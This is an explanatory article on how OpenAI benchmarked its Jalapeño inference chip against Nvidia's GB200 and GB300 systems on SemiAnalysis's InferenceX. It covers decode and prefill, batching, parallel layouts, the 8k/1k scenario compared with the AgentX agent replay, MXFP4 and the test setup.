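# How OpenAI benchmarked Jalapeño against Nvidia GB300 on SemiAnalysis InferenceX

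## What OpenAI tested, and the terms needed to read the results

OpenAI presented the first measured results for Jalapeño, a chip it designed to run language models, on 25 August 2026 at Hot Chips, a conference on processor design. Richard Ho, who leads the company's hardware programme, gave the talk with Ravi Narayanaswami and Chris Leary. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) follows it slide by slide. OpenAI's written statement from the same day, *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), gives two headline ranges. At peak throughput, when the system is loaded to process the most text per second, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia systems in the comparison. Its end-to-end latency, the time from sending a request to receiving the last piece of the answer, was 1.7 to 3.6 times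 lower. The statement also claims 2.1 to 4.1 times higher performance on "highly interactive workloads", but it doesn't define performance, and none of the ratios in its appendix is 2.1.

OpenAI ran three open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download: its own GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1 with 670 billion parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with a trillion. It compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's GB300 on DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, but with the GB200, an earlier product of the same Blackwell generation, on GPT-OSS 120B. The GPT-OSS comparison sets the top of the headline range for work per watt and the bottom of the one for latency. Against GB300 alone, the ranges are about 1.5 to 1.7 for work per watt and 3.4 to 3.6 for latency.

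All the figures come from InferenceX, a public benchmark run by the research firm SemiAnalysis. In the talk, OpenAI gave priority to two measures, the time to the last token and the number of tokens per joule, which is the same as tokens per second per watt. According to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), SemiAnalysis's own account of the chip, OpenAI did so because it is shorter of data-centre power than of money or floor space. The choice also suits Jalapeño because its package has half the power rating of GB300's, so it could process fewer tokens per chip and still process more per watt.

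OpenAI designed Jalapeño only for inference, which means running models that have already been trained. OpenAI (2026) announced the chip on 24 June 2026 with Broadcom, which handled the silicon implementation and networking. Celestica worked on the boards and racks. Each chip has 216 GiB of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory dies beside the processor. The chip can read from this memory at 15.4 terabytes per second. A rack holds 128 chips in 16 trays of eight, and OpenAI can link 16 racks into one system of 2,048 chips. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* reports that the company expects only a limited number of systems in 2026 and has no plans to sell the chip. Outsiders therefore cannot rerun the Jalapeño tests, though they can rent Nvidia's GB300 systems and rerun those tests.

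### How a language model answers a request

A language model processes and generates text in pieces called tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. It produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it.

Work on a request begins with prefill, in which the system passes the whole prompt through the model at once and produces the first token of the answer. During prefill, the model's attention layers, which relate each token to the earlier ones, compute two sets of numbers for every token, called its keys and values. The system saves these in memory as the KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the entire text again for every token it adds.

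Then comes decode. In each step the system feeds in the newest token, reads the model's weights and the KV cache from memory, computes one further token, and adds that token's keys and values to the cache. An answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand such steps, and no step can start before the previous one has finished. (Speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens ahead and checks them together, loosens this rule. OpenAI did not use it on Jalapeño.)

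The two phases strain different parts of the chip. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, explain this with the roofline model, a standard way of estimating how fast a chip can run a given piece of work:

achievable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations a workload performs for each byte it fetches from memory. Dividing a chip's peak operations per second by its memory bandwidth gives the intensity below which its arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data. Jalapeño's published specifications are 13.4 quadrillion four-bit operations per second and 15.4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, so its threshold is about 870 operations per byte.

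Prefill is well above the line because the chip uses each weight it fetches for every token in the prompt. With an 8,000-token prompt, that is thousands of uses per read. In decode with a single user, each read serves one token. The gap is similar in attention. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the intensity of standard attention with 16-bit numbers as about half the prompt length during prefill, or around 4,000 for an 8,000-token prompt, and about 1 during decode. Arithmetic therefore limits prefill, and memory bandwidth limits decode.

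Hardware has become less suited to decode. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, point out that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. They add that, as of their writing, nobody had designed a GPU or a Google TPU solely for language-model inference, which is the gap OpenAI had in mind with Jalapeño.

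### Batching, and what it costs each user

Batching reduces the time that arithmetic units sit idle during decode. The system works on many users' answers together, so it can read the weights once for all of them. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives a formula for the batch size at which the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. With four-bit weights and Jalapeño's specification, the formula gives about 220 simultaneous requests. The three models in this test would need larger batches to reach that point, because each token uses only a fraction of their weights.

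Batching does nothing for the KV cache, however. Every user has a separate one, and the system must read all of them at every step. How To Scale Your Model puts the minimum time for a decode step, at small batch sizes, as

step time = (batch size × KV cache per request + size of the weights) ÷ memory bandwidth

and works through an example: LLaMA 2-13B, an older model from Meta, with 8,192 tokens of context on eight TPU chips. The weights take 26 GB and each user's cache 6.7 GB. With one user a step takes at least 4.98 milliseconds, which is about 200 tokens per second. With 16 users it takes 20.3 milliseconds. The system as a whole now produces 788 tokens per second, nearly four times as many, but each user receives only 49. Beyond 16 users the chips run out of memory.

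Speed depends heavily on the size of the cache. If the cache were one-fifth the size, the same 16 users would each get 138 tokens per second, and the system would produce 2,212 in total. Patel and Singh estimate that DeepSeek's form of attention shrinks the cache roughly tenfold compared with the standard kind. Because cache size can differ this much between models, a chip's results on one model are a poor guide to its results on another.

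Throughput is the total number of tokens per second across all users, and interactivity is the number of tokens per second each user receives. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compares the choice between them to choosing between a bus, which moves more people for the money, and a racing car, which gets one or two people there sooner. An operator can favor either one or balance the two on the same hardware, mostly by changing the concurrency, the number of requests the system serves at once.

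Three measures describe how long a user waits. Time to first token (TTFT) is the time from sending a request to receiving the first token of the answer. It depends mainly on prefill and any queue before it. Time between tokens (TBT) is the gap between one output token and the next. It is the inverse of interactivity, so a TBT of 5 milliseconds means 200 tokens per second. End-to-end latency is the time the whole request takes, roughly TTFT plus TBT times the number of remaining tokens. For a long answer, most of this time comes after the first token.

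The following numbers are invented. They describe one imaginary system that answers every request with 1,000 tokens, in three different set-ups.

| Operating point (invented) | Concurrency | TTFT | TBT | Interactivity (tokens/s per user) | End-to-end latency | Throughput (output tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 s | 5 ms | 200 | 5.2 s | 190 |
| B | 32 | 1.0 s | 25 ms | 40 | 26.0 s | 1,230 |
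| C | 64 | 2.0 s | 20 ms | 50 | 22.0 s | 2,910 |

Point C gives each user more tokens per second than B and gives the operator more than twice the throughput, so nobody would choose B. It is probably a bad way of dividing the model among the chips. Choosing between A and C trades speed for the user against throughput for the operator. A and C form the Pareto frontier of this small set, which is the set of points where neither quantity can rise without the other falling. A benchmark such as InferenceX measures many more points and plots the frontier as a curve.

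Patel and colleagues warn against looking only at maximum throughput because one system can beat another at one end of the curve and lose at the other. OpenAI's headline work-per-watt range belongs, by definition, to the heavily loaded end. The latencies behind its other headline range are so short that they must come from the lightly loaded end, so no user or operator gets both advantages at once. OpenAI's stronger claim is that Jalapeño's curve lies above Nvidia's along its whole length, and the evidence for that is the curves rather than the two ranges.

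### Dividing a model among chips

Large models do not fit on one chip. A trillion parameters at four bits each take about half a terabyte, as Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* notes, so Kimi K2.5 would fill more than two Jalapeño chips before the system stored any KV cache. How an operator divides the model among chips moves every point on the curve.

**Tensor parallelism** cuts each weight matrix into slices and gives every chip one slice. The chips read their slices at the same time, which combines their memory bandwidth and shortens each decode step, so it suits serving a few users very fast. However, the chips must stop several times in every layer of the model to combine their partial results (an operation called an all-reduce). By Erdil's rough approximation for GPUs, an 80-layer model would spend about 1.2 milliseconds per token on this exchange with 8 chips and about 4.5 milliseconds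 with 64. Past some point, adding chips therefore makes each token slower. The messages are small, so the network's delay matters more than its capacity. OpenAI said at Hot Chips that if memory bandwidth were the only limit, a 128-chip rack could generate 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second per user without speculative decoding, but that the real system is well below that. In SemiAnalysis's description of the runs, "TP8" means tensor parallelism over eight chips and "TP32" means tensor parallelism over 32.

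**Expert parallelism** applies to mixture-of-experts models, including all three in the test. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them; DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1, has 256. With expert parallelism, each chip holds different experts, and tokens travel across the network to the chips they need and back. Patel and colleagues describe this all-to-all traffic as more demanding than an all-reduce, and at small batch sizes some chips may get much more work than others. Expert parallelism makes more sense with many users, and the higher-concurrency Jalapeño points for GPT-OSS use it over eight chips ("EP8"). OpenAI designed the network to give each chip 600 gigabytes per second inside the rack, where tensor parallelism needs it, and 200 between racks for expert-parallel traffic.

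**Disaggregated serving** runs prefill on one pool of chips and decode on another, and moves the KV cache between them over the network. When both phases share the same chips, each new prompt interrupts the answers already in progress. Separate pools avoid this and let the operator tune each pool for its own phase. In the DeepSeek runs that Patel and colleagues report, disaggregated setups processed more tokens per GPU than single-pool ones at almost every level of interactivity.

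OpenAI decided against disaggregation for Jalapeño. It argues that the balance between prompts and answers shifts in real traffic, so with a fixed split one pool sits idle while requests queue for the other, and that moving the cache takes time and energy. The decision surprised Shan and colleagues, given how much Nvidia's and AMD's chips gain from disaggregation, but they find the reasoning sound for changeable workloads. They accept that disaggregation can still perform better where demand is large, stable and predictable. The InferenceX scenario OpenAI used is very predictable, with prompts of nominally 8,000 tokens and answers of nominally 1,000. In this respect at least, the test favours Nvidia, because its systems can use a split tuned to that one ratio and the test does not reward Jalapeño for handling a changing one.

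## How InferenceX tests a system, and what the 8k/1k scenario leaves out

SemiAnalysis launched the benchmark on 9 October 2025 under the name InferenceMAX. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) explained in *InferenceMAX™* that the software that runs language models improves every few days, so a speed measured once soon goes out of date. SemiAnalysis therefore reran its tests every night on hundreds of chips and published the results on a free dashboard. The first version covered seven Nvidia and AMD systems and three models. OpenAI later ran two of those models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on Jalapeño. Chen and colleagues had picked those two partly as stand-ins for OpenAI's closed models, whose architecture they could only infer.

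InferenceX v2 followed in February 2026 with a new name, GB300 systems, wider coverage of disaggregated serving and an accuracy check. SemiAnalysis also ended the nightly reruns because there were too many combinations, and now repeats a test only when its settings or software change. On 24 August 2026, *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced the third version, which added a scenario built from recorded coding-agent sessions. OpenAI presented Jalapeño the next day with results from only the older kind of scenario.

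SemiAnalysis runs the benchmark but depends on the companies it ranks for much of the hardware. Nvidia gave it access to GB200 and GB300 racks and to servers with its other recent GPUs. AMD supplied its own chips, and cloud companies including Oracle, CoreWeave and Crusoe contributed computing time. Engineers from Nvidia and AMD also help tune and debug the runs on their hardware. Peter Hoeschele, a vice-president at OpenAI, endorsed the benchmark in the launch article. OpenAI was then a large buyer of the chips being tested, and ten months later it used the benchmark to present its own chip, Jalapeño.

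Openness is the main safeguard against all these interests. SemiAnalysis publishes the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change it, and runs the tests on GitHub's public automation service, where outsiders can read the logs. Readers can click a point on the dashboard to see its configuration and follow a link to the run. Others can copy the code and publish their own numbers, but AMD's copy, ROCm's *InferenceX™, Open Source Continuous Inference Benchmark & Performance Research Platform*, carries a notice that only SemiAnalysis's repository holds official results.

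### One run, step by step

Chen and colleagues and Patel and colleagues describe the procedure for the fixed-length scenarios, which goes as follows.

1. A developer changes a configuration and notes the change in the repository's changelog. When the change enters the main code, an automated workflow looks up the affected settings in a master file: model, number format, prompt and answer lengths, parallel layout and so on. It starts a separate job for each combination.
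2. The job starts an inference server on the chips under test. This is the software that accepts requests and schedules the work, either one of the open-source programs vLLM and SGLang or Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM.
3. A second program, the client, makes up prompts from random tokens. SemiAnalysis adapted it from vLLM's own benchmarking script.
4. The client sends requests as fast as the server will take them, up to a cap on the number open at once, such as 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. In effect, a new request starts whenever an old one finishes, which holds the concurrency at the cap.
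5. The client records the timings. It sends enough requests that delays at the start, such as compiling code on first use, have little weight in the result.
6. For representative configurations, SemiAnalysis also has the model answer questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and scores the answers.
7. SemiAnalysis repeats the test at other concurrencies and with other parallel layouts, and draws the curve through the points on the Pareto frontier.

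The cap in step 4 makes results easy to compare because every system handles the same steady load. But that load never surges, so the test can't show how long requests would queue if many users arrived at once.

Step 5 caused a dispute before the launch. Nvidia had included a warm-up phase in its DeepSeek configuration, so some of the code was already compiled when the timing began. AMD noticed and asked whether it could do the same. SemiAnalysis had never stated a rule, and it agreed with both companies to forbid warm-up and instead make the DeepSeek test up to five times longer. The dispute shows the value of publishing configurations, since a competitor found the difference. It also shows that results can depend heavily on a setting that doesn't appear in the final chart.

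The accuracy check in step 6 guards against high speeds that result from errors. A wrong setting can cut answers short or corrupt the arithmetic without slowing the server. Patel and colleagues report that the check exposed faults in one way of dividing GPT-OSS's attention layers among chips. Quilici and colleagues describe a more severe failure with MiniMax M3, a Chinese open-weight model. The software did not pass the KV cache from the prefill chips to the decode chips, and the model scored zero on GSM8K.

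Passing GSM8K rules out gross faults, but the test is weak at detecting subtler ones, so two systems that pass may not give equally good answers. Current models get nearly every question right, and developers often tune compressed versions of a model on well-known problem sets like this one. Patel and colleagues acknowledge both points and say that a harder test might reveal larger losses from low-precision arithmetic.

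Because of step 7, the finished curve combines many different set-ups. On an eight-GPU B200 server running DeepSeek R1 in 8k/1k, Patel and colleagues found that pure tensor parallelism was best for up to 16 simultaneous requests. At around 32 requests, half or more of the model's experts are in use at any step, and it is better to spread them across the GPUs while still splitting the attention layers. Above about 128, the best set-up has each GPU handle attention for its own group of users. A server set up in one of these ways covers only one stretch of the curve, and its operator must reconfigure it to reach the rest.

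### The exact lengths

In OpenAI's "nominal 8k/1k" scenario, prompts are at most 8,192 tokens long and answers at most 1,024. Chen and colleagues chose this ratio to represent summarising a document. According to Patel and colleagues, the benchmark draws each length uniformly at random from between 80 and 100 per cent of the maximum. Prompts therefore run from about 6,554 to 8,192 tokens and average about 7,370. Answers run from about 819 to 1,024 and average about 920.

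The average request is thus a tenth shorter than its label. This does not affect a comparison in which both systems follow the same rule, but it does affect speeds calculated from published latencies. Dividing 1,024 tokens by the decode time gives a figure about 11 per cent too high. An auditor should also check whether a run varied the length of its answers, because the launch article mentions random variation only for prompts, while the February 2026 article applies it to both. A system that wrote the full 1,024 tokens every time would decode about 11 per cent more tokens per request than one whose answer lengths were drawn from the range.

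Eight of every nine tokens in this scenario belong to the prompt, so prefill is the bottleneck under heavy load. Patel and colleagues report that the disaggregated set-ups at that end of the curve devote more servers to prefill than to decode, in some cases four prefill groups to one decode group. At the fast end, more servers go to decode, because a few users generate little prefill work but each still needs about a thousand decode steps.

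### Vendors' settings and the date of a result

Chipmakers do much of the tuning themselves. For the launch, SemiAnalysis asked AMD and Nvidia to submit configurations reasonably close to those in their public deployment guides, and Nvidia also supplied the specific configurations behind the GB200 curve for DeepSeek R1. A company could submit something no customer would run. SemiAnalysis complains in *About InferenceX* that participants in static benchmarks often submit software built for the benchmark itself. To avoid this, it prefers standard releases of vLLM and SGLang and their published recipes. But until about January 2026, AMD's results came from private versions of the software, and Patel and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with later results.

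Even honest benchmark results depend on how much engineering work each chip has received, which explains part of the gap between chip generations. Nvidia's older Hopper chips did badly on Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter model, but SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* points out that nobody had yet written the specialised code they needed.

Software updates can move the curves quickly. In the February 2026 article, Patel and colleagues report that the maximum throughput of GB200 on DeepSeek R1 had risen 20 per cent in a little over a month, on unchanged hardware. AMD's MI355X nearly doubled its throughput on the same model between December 2025 and January 2026. The older H200 had not improved in four months because its software was already close to the chip's limit. The largest jumps come just after a model's release. SemiAnalysis records the MI355X going from 20 to 2,256 tokens per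 second per chip on DeepSeek V4 Pro in 26 days, though the starting figure came from software that barely worked.

A change the size of GB200's would significantly affect the Jalapeño comparison. If GB300 processed 20 per cent more tokens at peak than in the results OpenAI used, a lead of 1.5 times in work per watt would fall to 1.25. Jalapeño's software will presumably improve too, and may have more room to improve because it is newer. The ratios depend on the software each system was running when it was tested as much as on the chips.

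Software can shift the low-latency end of the curve even more. An article of 10 August 2026 in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* covers TileRT, a program that compiles the whole decode phase into a single piece of code that stays resident on the GPU. GPUs ordinarily launch thousands of small pieces one after another and lose time between them. In the 8k/1k scenario on the open-weight model GLM-5, the fastest earlier result was 181 tokens per second for a single user, on GB300. With TileRT, a server with eight older B200 GPUs reached 340. TileRT serves only one request at a time and supports only a few models, none of which are among the three OpenAI ran. Still, the result suggests that Nvidia's published latencies reflect how its GPUs are usually programmed as well as what the hardware can do. This matters for the comparison with Jalapeño because OpenAI's largest ratios are in latency.

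### What a single random request cannot test

The main criticism of 8k/1k is that it no longer resembles most of the work data centres do. Each request is one prompt and one answer, and the server then discards everything. A coding agent, by contrast, sends the model a task, receives an instruction to run a tool, runs it, appends the output to the conversation and sends all of it back, often tens or hundreds of times. Almost all of each new prompt is text the model has already processed.

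A server can exploit this with prefix caching. It keeps the KV cache from earlier turns, and when a new prompt begins with the same text it computes keys and values only for the part that is new. InferenceX switches prefix caching off in the fixed-length scenarios, since two random prompts have practically nothing in common. Two other parts of a real system then have little to do:

- The router decides which server, or which group of chips, receives a request. In 8k/1k any idle one will do. In a long conversation, the right one is usually the one that holds the cache.
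- Cache offload moves saved keys and values out of the chip's fast memory into the host computer's ordinary memory, and brings them back when the conversation resumes. In 8k/1k no conversation ever resumes.

The Georgia Tech Systems for AI Lab (2026) made the same criticism in March, before AgentX came out. It compared simple workloads to unit tests in software engineering, which check one component on its own, and agentic workloads to integration tests, which check whether the components work together. SemiAnalysis had published little besides fixed-length tests for ten months, but it now largely agrees. Quilici and colleagues at the firm call these tests an inaccurate way to measure current workloads.

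AgentX replaces them. SemiAnalysis staff routed their everyday use of coding agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Code, through a program that logged each request. The firm collected more than 8,000 sessions, which had cost over $3 million to run, and published 393. To protect privacy, it replaced each block of 64 tokens with a code. Matching codes show where two prompts share a beginning, so a replay can fill the blocks with synthetic text and still reproduce the pattern of reuse.

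The replay starts each session at a random point between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through, fills the caches, and then measures for an hour. It keeps the pauses while the agent ran its tools and the bursts of traffic when an agent started several sub-agents at once. Anyone with a suitable server can run it using the command in NVIDIA's *InferenceX AgentX MVP Benchmark*.

The two scenarios differ in almost every way. The cache-hit rate in the table comes from SemiAnalysis, and the other AgentX figures come from Quilici and colleagues.

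| | 8k/1k | AgentX 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | 6,554 to 8,192 tokens | median 142,000 |
| Answer length | 819 to 1,024 tokens | median 444 |
| Requests per conversation | one | often tens or hundreds |
| Share of prompt available from cache | none | median 99.2%, in theory |
| Pause before the next turn | no next turn | median 3.84 seconds |
| Concurrency counts | requests | agent sessions |

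Agent requests have a median input of about 140,000 tokens and a median cache-hit rate of 99.2 per cent, so a typical one would leave only about 1,100 tokens to prefill. This figure is rough because it combines two separate medians. An average 8k/1k request leaves about 7,370 tokens to prefill, but the agent request has a context about 19 times as long, which the model must attend to for every token it writes. When the cache works, 8k/1k therefore has too much prefill and far too little pressure on memory to represent agent traffic. If the cache fails, the server has to prefill all 140,000 tokens again.

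Quilici and colleagues saw this happen on one GB200 set-up running MiniMax M3. Each of four GPUs kept its own part of the cache, and sessions often returned to the wrong GPU. With 32 sessions, the system found 28.8 per cent of the prompt text in its cache, out of a possible 96 per cent. With 40 sessions, it processed 40 per cent fewer tokens than a simpler layout of the same chips, and its slowest responses took more than three times as long to produce a first token.

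The size of a chip's memory also begins to matter. A B300 server running DeepSeek V4 Pro with 384 sessions found 91 per cent of the text in its GPUs' own memory. A B200 server, whose GPUs have two-thirds as much memory, found only 73 per cent there with about half as many sessions, and fetched nearly 20 per cent from the host. OpenAI has published no AgentX results for Jalapeño, so it isn't clear how it would fare. Each chip has 216 GiB of memory (about 232 gigabytes), which is less than GB300's 288 gigabytes but about 60 per cent more per watt of rated chip power.

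AgentX also has weaknesses. Its sessions come from the staff of one research firm, who mostly used one product, and agent workloads vary a great deal. Artificial Analysis, a rival benchmarking company, built its agent test from coding tasks in public repositories. The average prompt in that test is about 27,000 tokens, more than three times the length of an 8k/1k prompt but less than a fifth of AgentX's median. Faster systems also get through more of the sessions during the replay, so two systems don't run quite the same work.

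### When the ranking changes

The AgentX results on MiniMax M3 suggest that a simplified test may not rank systems in the same order as a realistic one. GB200 and GB300 are rack-scale systems, in which 72 GPUs share Nvidia's fast NVLink connections. The B200 and B300 servers connect only eight GPUs this way and use a much slower network beyond that. The larger group is a great advantage in the 8k/1k scenario on Kimi K2.5, one of the models OpenAI used, where SemiAnalysis gives a peak of 12,587 tokens per second per GPU for GB200 and 4,021 for B200. But on MiniMax M3 under AgentX, Quilici and colleagues found that the eight-GPU servers beat both rack-scale systems on throughput per dollar.

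They trace this partly to Nvidia's router. Its work grows with the number and length of the conversations in progress, and it could become the bottleneck in the rack-scale systems. Also, no one had yet written well-tuned code for spreading this model across many GPUs, so the racks, which cost more per GPU, weren't putting their fast connections to use. Both are software problems, and Quilici and colleagues expect Nvidia to reduce them.

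The comparison is imperfect evidence that the workload alone reversed the order. The two results come from different models, and one is throughput per GPU while the other is throughput per dollar. Even in 8k/1k, the racks aren't always cheaper. Chen and colleagues found the B200 cheaper than the GB200 on DeepSeek R1 at speeds above 90 tokens per second per user.

AMD provides a cleaner example because the chip, model and serving software all stayed the same. On the day Kimi K3 came out, the MI355X could run it with vLLM for short, single-turn requests. But Quilici and colleagues report that the same combination was "completely unusable" for long, multi-turn conversations during the first week. This is the more worrying precedent for a new chip like Jalapeño, whose software has been used much less than AMD's. A good 8k/1k result shows that the core of the system works, but it shows little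 about the parts used only in long sessions.

Agent traffic is also relevant to OpenAI's decision against disaggregated serving, because the balance between prefill and decode shifts constantly in AgentX. Results so far are mixed. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, AMD's disaggregated setup performed only slightly better than its single-pool one under heavy load, and worse when serving a few users quickly. Nvidia's most competitive systems on the same model still use disaggregation. The technique can evidently still be useful when traffic shifts, though it may be harder to get right.

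### The case for 8k/1k

The 8k/1k scenario is unrealistically simple, but that simplicity is also its main merit. With no cache to manage and no conversation to route, the result depends mostly on the chip and the low-level code that runs on it. Quilici and colleagues defend keeping the scenario for this reason, citing a change to AMD's code that produced a 2.3 per cent gain on fixed-length requests. In an agent replay, differences in caching and scheduling can hide a gain that small. The simpler test is therefore more useful to an engineer checking whether a piece of code got faster, or to a reader who wants to know how good a new chip is.

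The 8k/1k scenario is also easier to apply consistently to very different machines. Random prompts need no dataset, and a company with a new chip can take part before it has built a router or a system for offloading caches. This was a practical consideration for OpenAI, which was testing the first silicon version of Jalapeño.

SemiAnalysis has also run the scenario publicly since October 2025 on several generations of Nvidia and AMD hardware, which gave OpenAI a baseline it had not produced itself. AgentX 1.0, by contrast, was one day old at the time of the Hot Chips talk, and its results were changing quickly. By 21 August, improvements to vLLM had put Nvidia's B200 ahead of AMD's MI355X in performance per dollar on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Two weeks after the talk, vLLM (2026) reported up to 130,000 tokens per second per GPU on that model in AgentX. That figure presumably includes tokens read from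 the server's cache, so it shouldn't be compared with an 8k/1k result.

8k/1k results are a reasonable floor for short conversations, where prefix caching can only reduce work, but not for long agent sessions. Patel and colleagues describe them as a floor because a real service would have prefix caching switched on and so do at least as well. But when an agent is 140,000 tokens into a session, every decode step has to read far more cache, and a single routing mistake can require more prefill than a dozen 8k/1k requests.

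## Running the three models on Jalapeño, and who checked the runs

OpenAI ran the 8k/1k scenario on Jalapeño in its own laboratory, using serving software it doesn't publish, and SemiAnalysis staff visited to check the runs. Most InferenceX results come from a public workflow whose logs anyone can read. Readers judging the Jalapeño figures have to look instead at which models OpenAI picked, how it set up the chips, and what SemiAnalysis confirmed.

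### The three models

All three are mixture-of-experts models. In most of their layers, a router scores the experts for each token. The few with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5 also have one shared expert in each of these layers that processes every token. The total number of parameters therefore determines how much memory a model needs, while the number of active parameters, those used for a single token, determines how much the chips must read and compute for one user.

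The table gives the developers' own specifications. The last row is calculated as if all weights were four-bit, so the real files are somewhat larger.

| | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 117 billion | 671 billion | 1 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 5.1 billion | 37 billion | 32 billion |
| Layers | 36 | 61 | 61 |
| Experts per layer | 128 | 256 plus 1 shared | 384 plus 1 shared |
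| Experts used per token | 4 | 8 plus the shared one | 8 plus the shared one |
| Attention | grouped-query | multi-head latent | multi-head latent |
| Weight format at release | MXFP4 (experts) | 8-bit floating point | 4-bit integer (experts) |
| Approximate size at four bits | 62 GB | 356 GB | 531 GB |

The saving from using few experts shrinks as the load rises, because different users' tokens go to different experts. If the router spreads tokens evenly, then

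share of experts in use = 1 − (1 − k/n)^B

where n is the number of experts in a layer, k the number each token uses, and B the number of tokens in the batch. For R1, one user occupies about 3 per cent of the experts at each step, 32 users about 64 per cent, and 128 users about 98 per cent. A heavily loaded system reads nearly the whole model for every step of decode, while a system with one user reads only a sliver of it.

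The models also keep the KV cache small. GPT-OSS uses grouped-query attention, which lets several attention heads share one set of keys and values, and it limits every second layer to the most recent 128 tokens. The other two use multi-head latent attention (MLA), a DeepSeek method that stores one compressed vector per token in each layer. At 16 bits per number, an 8,192-token context takes about 0.3 GB in GPT-OSS and 0.6 GB in each of the others, compared with 6.7 GB in LLaMA 2-13B, a far smaller model. All three therefore need little memory for the cache at the prompt lengths in this test.

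ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI chose GPT-OSS because it tests the limits of latency, R1 because it suits draft models, and Kimi K2.5 because it shows scaling across many chips.

GPT-OSS has so few active parameters that eight Jalapeño chips could read the weights for one token in well under a tenth of a millisecond, yet the shortest time between tokens that OpenAI reports for the model is 0.69 milliseconds. Nearly all of the wait must come from something else, such as chips exchanging partial results or operations starting up. The same is true of the larger models. Dividing the shortest time between tokens by the number of layers gives about 19 microseconds per layer for GPT-OSS, 23 for R1 and 24 for Kimi, although R1 has seven times as many active parameters as GPT-OSS. For a single user, speed on Jalapeño depends mostly on how many layers the model has and how long the fixed delays in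 each layer last. Shan and colleagues describe removing such delays as a main aim of the design.

Given OpenAI's stated reasons for choosing R1, it is an odd choice, because the Jalapeño runs used no draft model. R1 matters mainly for the comparison with Nvidia systems that did use one. Kimi is only a modest test of scaling, because its weights at four bits fit in the memory of three Jalapeño chips, and OpenAI says it can link 2,048 chips.

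Kimi also adds little variety, because Moonshot built it on the same general plan as DeepSeek's model, with the same attention, number of layers and compressed vector size. The three models therefore cover only about two architectures. Their similar design probably explains why the single-user speeds on R1 and Kimi are almost identical.

### MXFP4

OpenAI labels its R1 and Kimi charts "MXFP4" but gives no number format for GPT-OSS. It released GPT-OSS with the expert weights, which make up the vast majority of the model, already in MXFP4, so it presumably ran them in that format.

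MXFP4 is an open standard for storing numbers in about four bits each. Each block of 32 numbers shares an eight-bit scale, which is always a power of two. This takes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per number, compared with 16 in the format developers commonly use for training. The four bits can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign, and these values are multiplied by the scale to fit the block's range.

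If the largest number in a block is 0.70, the scale is 1/8. Dividing 0.70 by 1/8 gives 5.6, which rounds to 6, so the chip reads the number back as 0.75. In the same block, 0.30 becomes 0.25 and 0.03 becomes zero. Each error is small compared with the largest number in the block, but a model contains billions of these errors.

GPT-OSS came out in this format, and OpenAI trained it to tolerate the rounding. R1 came out in eight bits and Kimi's experts in a four-bit integer format, so someone had to convert both. Conversion can reduce accuracy, which is one reason to check the answers as well as the speed.

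ServeTheHome gives Jalapeño's peak rate as 13.4 quadrillion operations per second for multiplying MXFP4 numbers together. Reaching that rate requires both the weights and the intermediate results flowing through the model to be in four bits, but OpenAI's label doesn't include the format of the intermediate results. SemiAnalysis also sorts InferenceX results under the general heading "FP4", which can cover more than one format. Nvidia has its own, NVFP4, with smaller blocks and finer scales than MXFP4. An auditor should confirm which version of the weights each system ran before treating the work as identical.

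### How OpenAI set up the chips

The Jalapeño chips in the test were A0 silicon, the first version to come back from the factory. Shan and colleagues said that OpenAI sent the design for manufacture in November 2025 and had worked with actual chips for only three months by the time of the talk. A second version, B0, was then in production, and they said it delivered roughly 25 per cent more performance per watt.

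If the full 25 per cent gain in that forecast carried over to Kimi K2.5 and Nvidia's result didn't change, Jalapeño's lead in peak work per watt would grow from about 1.5 times to about 1.9 times. But the forecast is for a chip still in the factory, so it doesn't belong with the measured results.

ServeTheHome lists 13.4 quadrillion operations per second as Jalapeño's speed without specifying a version, but Shan and colleagues attribute that figure to B0. If A0, the version OpenAI tested, is slower, its balance point between arithmetic and memory is below the 870 operations per byte that the data sheet implies. That would change estimates of how close the chip came to its theoretical limit, but not the measured results.

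OpenAI used single-token prediction, in which each pass through the model yields one token, and ran prefill and decode on the same chips. It served the models with Teacup, its internal engine, whereas most InferenceX entries use open-source software such as vLLM or SGLang. OpenAI began with TP8, which takes up one tray, and later added TP32, which takes up four, for a large model that Shan and colleagues don't name. The busier GPT-OSS points use EP8, so each chip holds 16 of the 128 experts in a layer.

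Even TP32 uses only a quarter of one rack, so the results don't show how Jalapeño performs when a model spans a whole rack, let alone the 16 linked racks that OpenAI describes.

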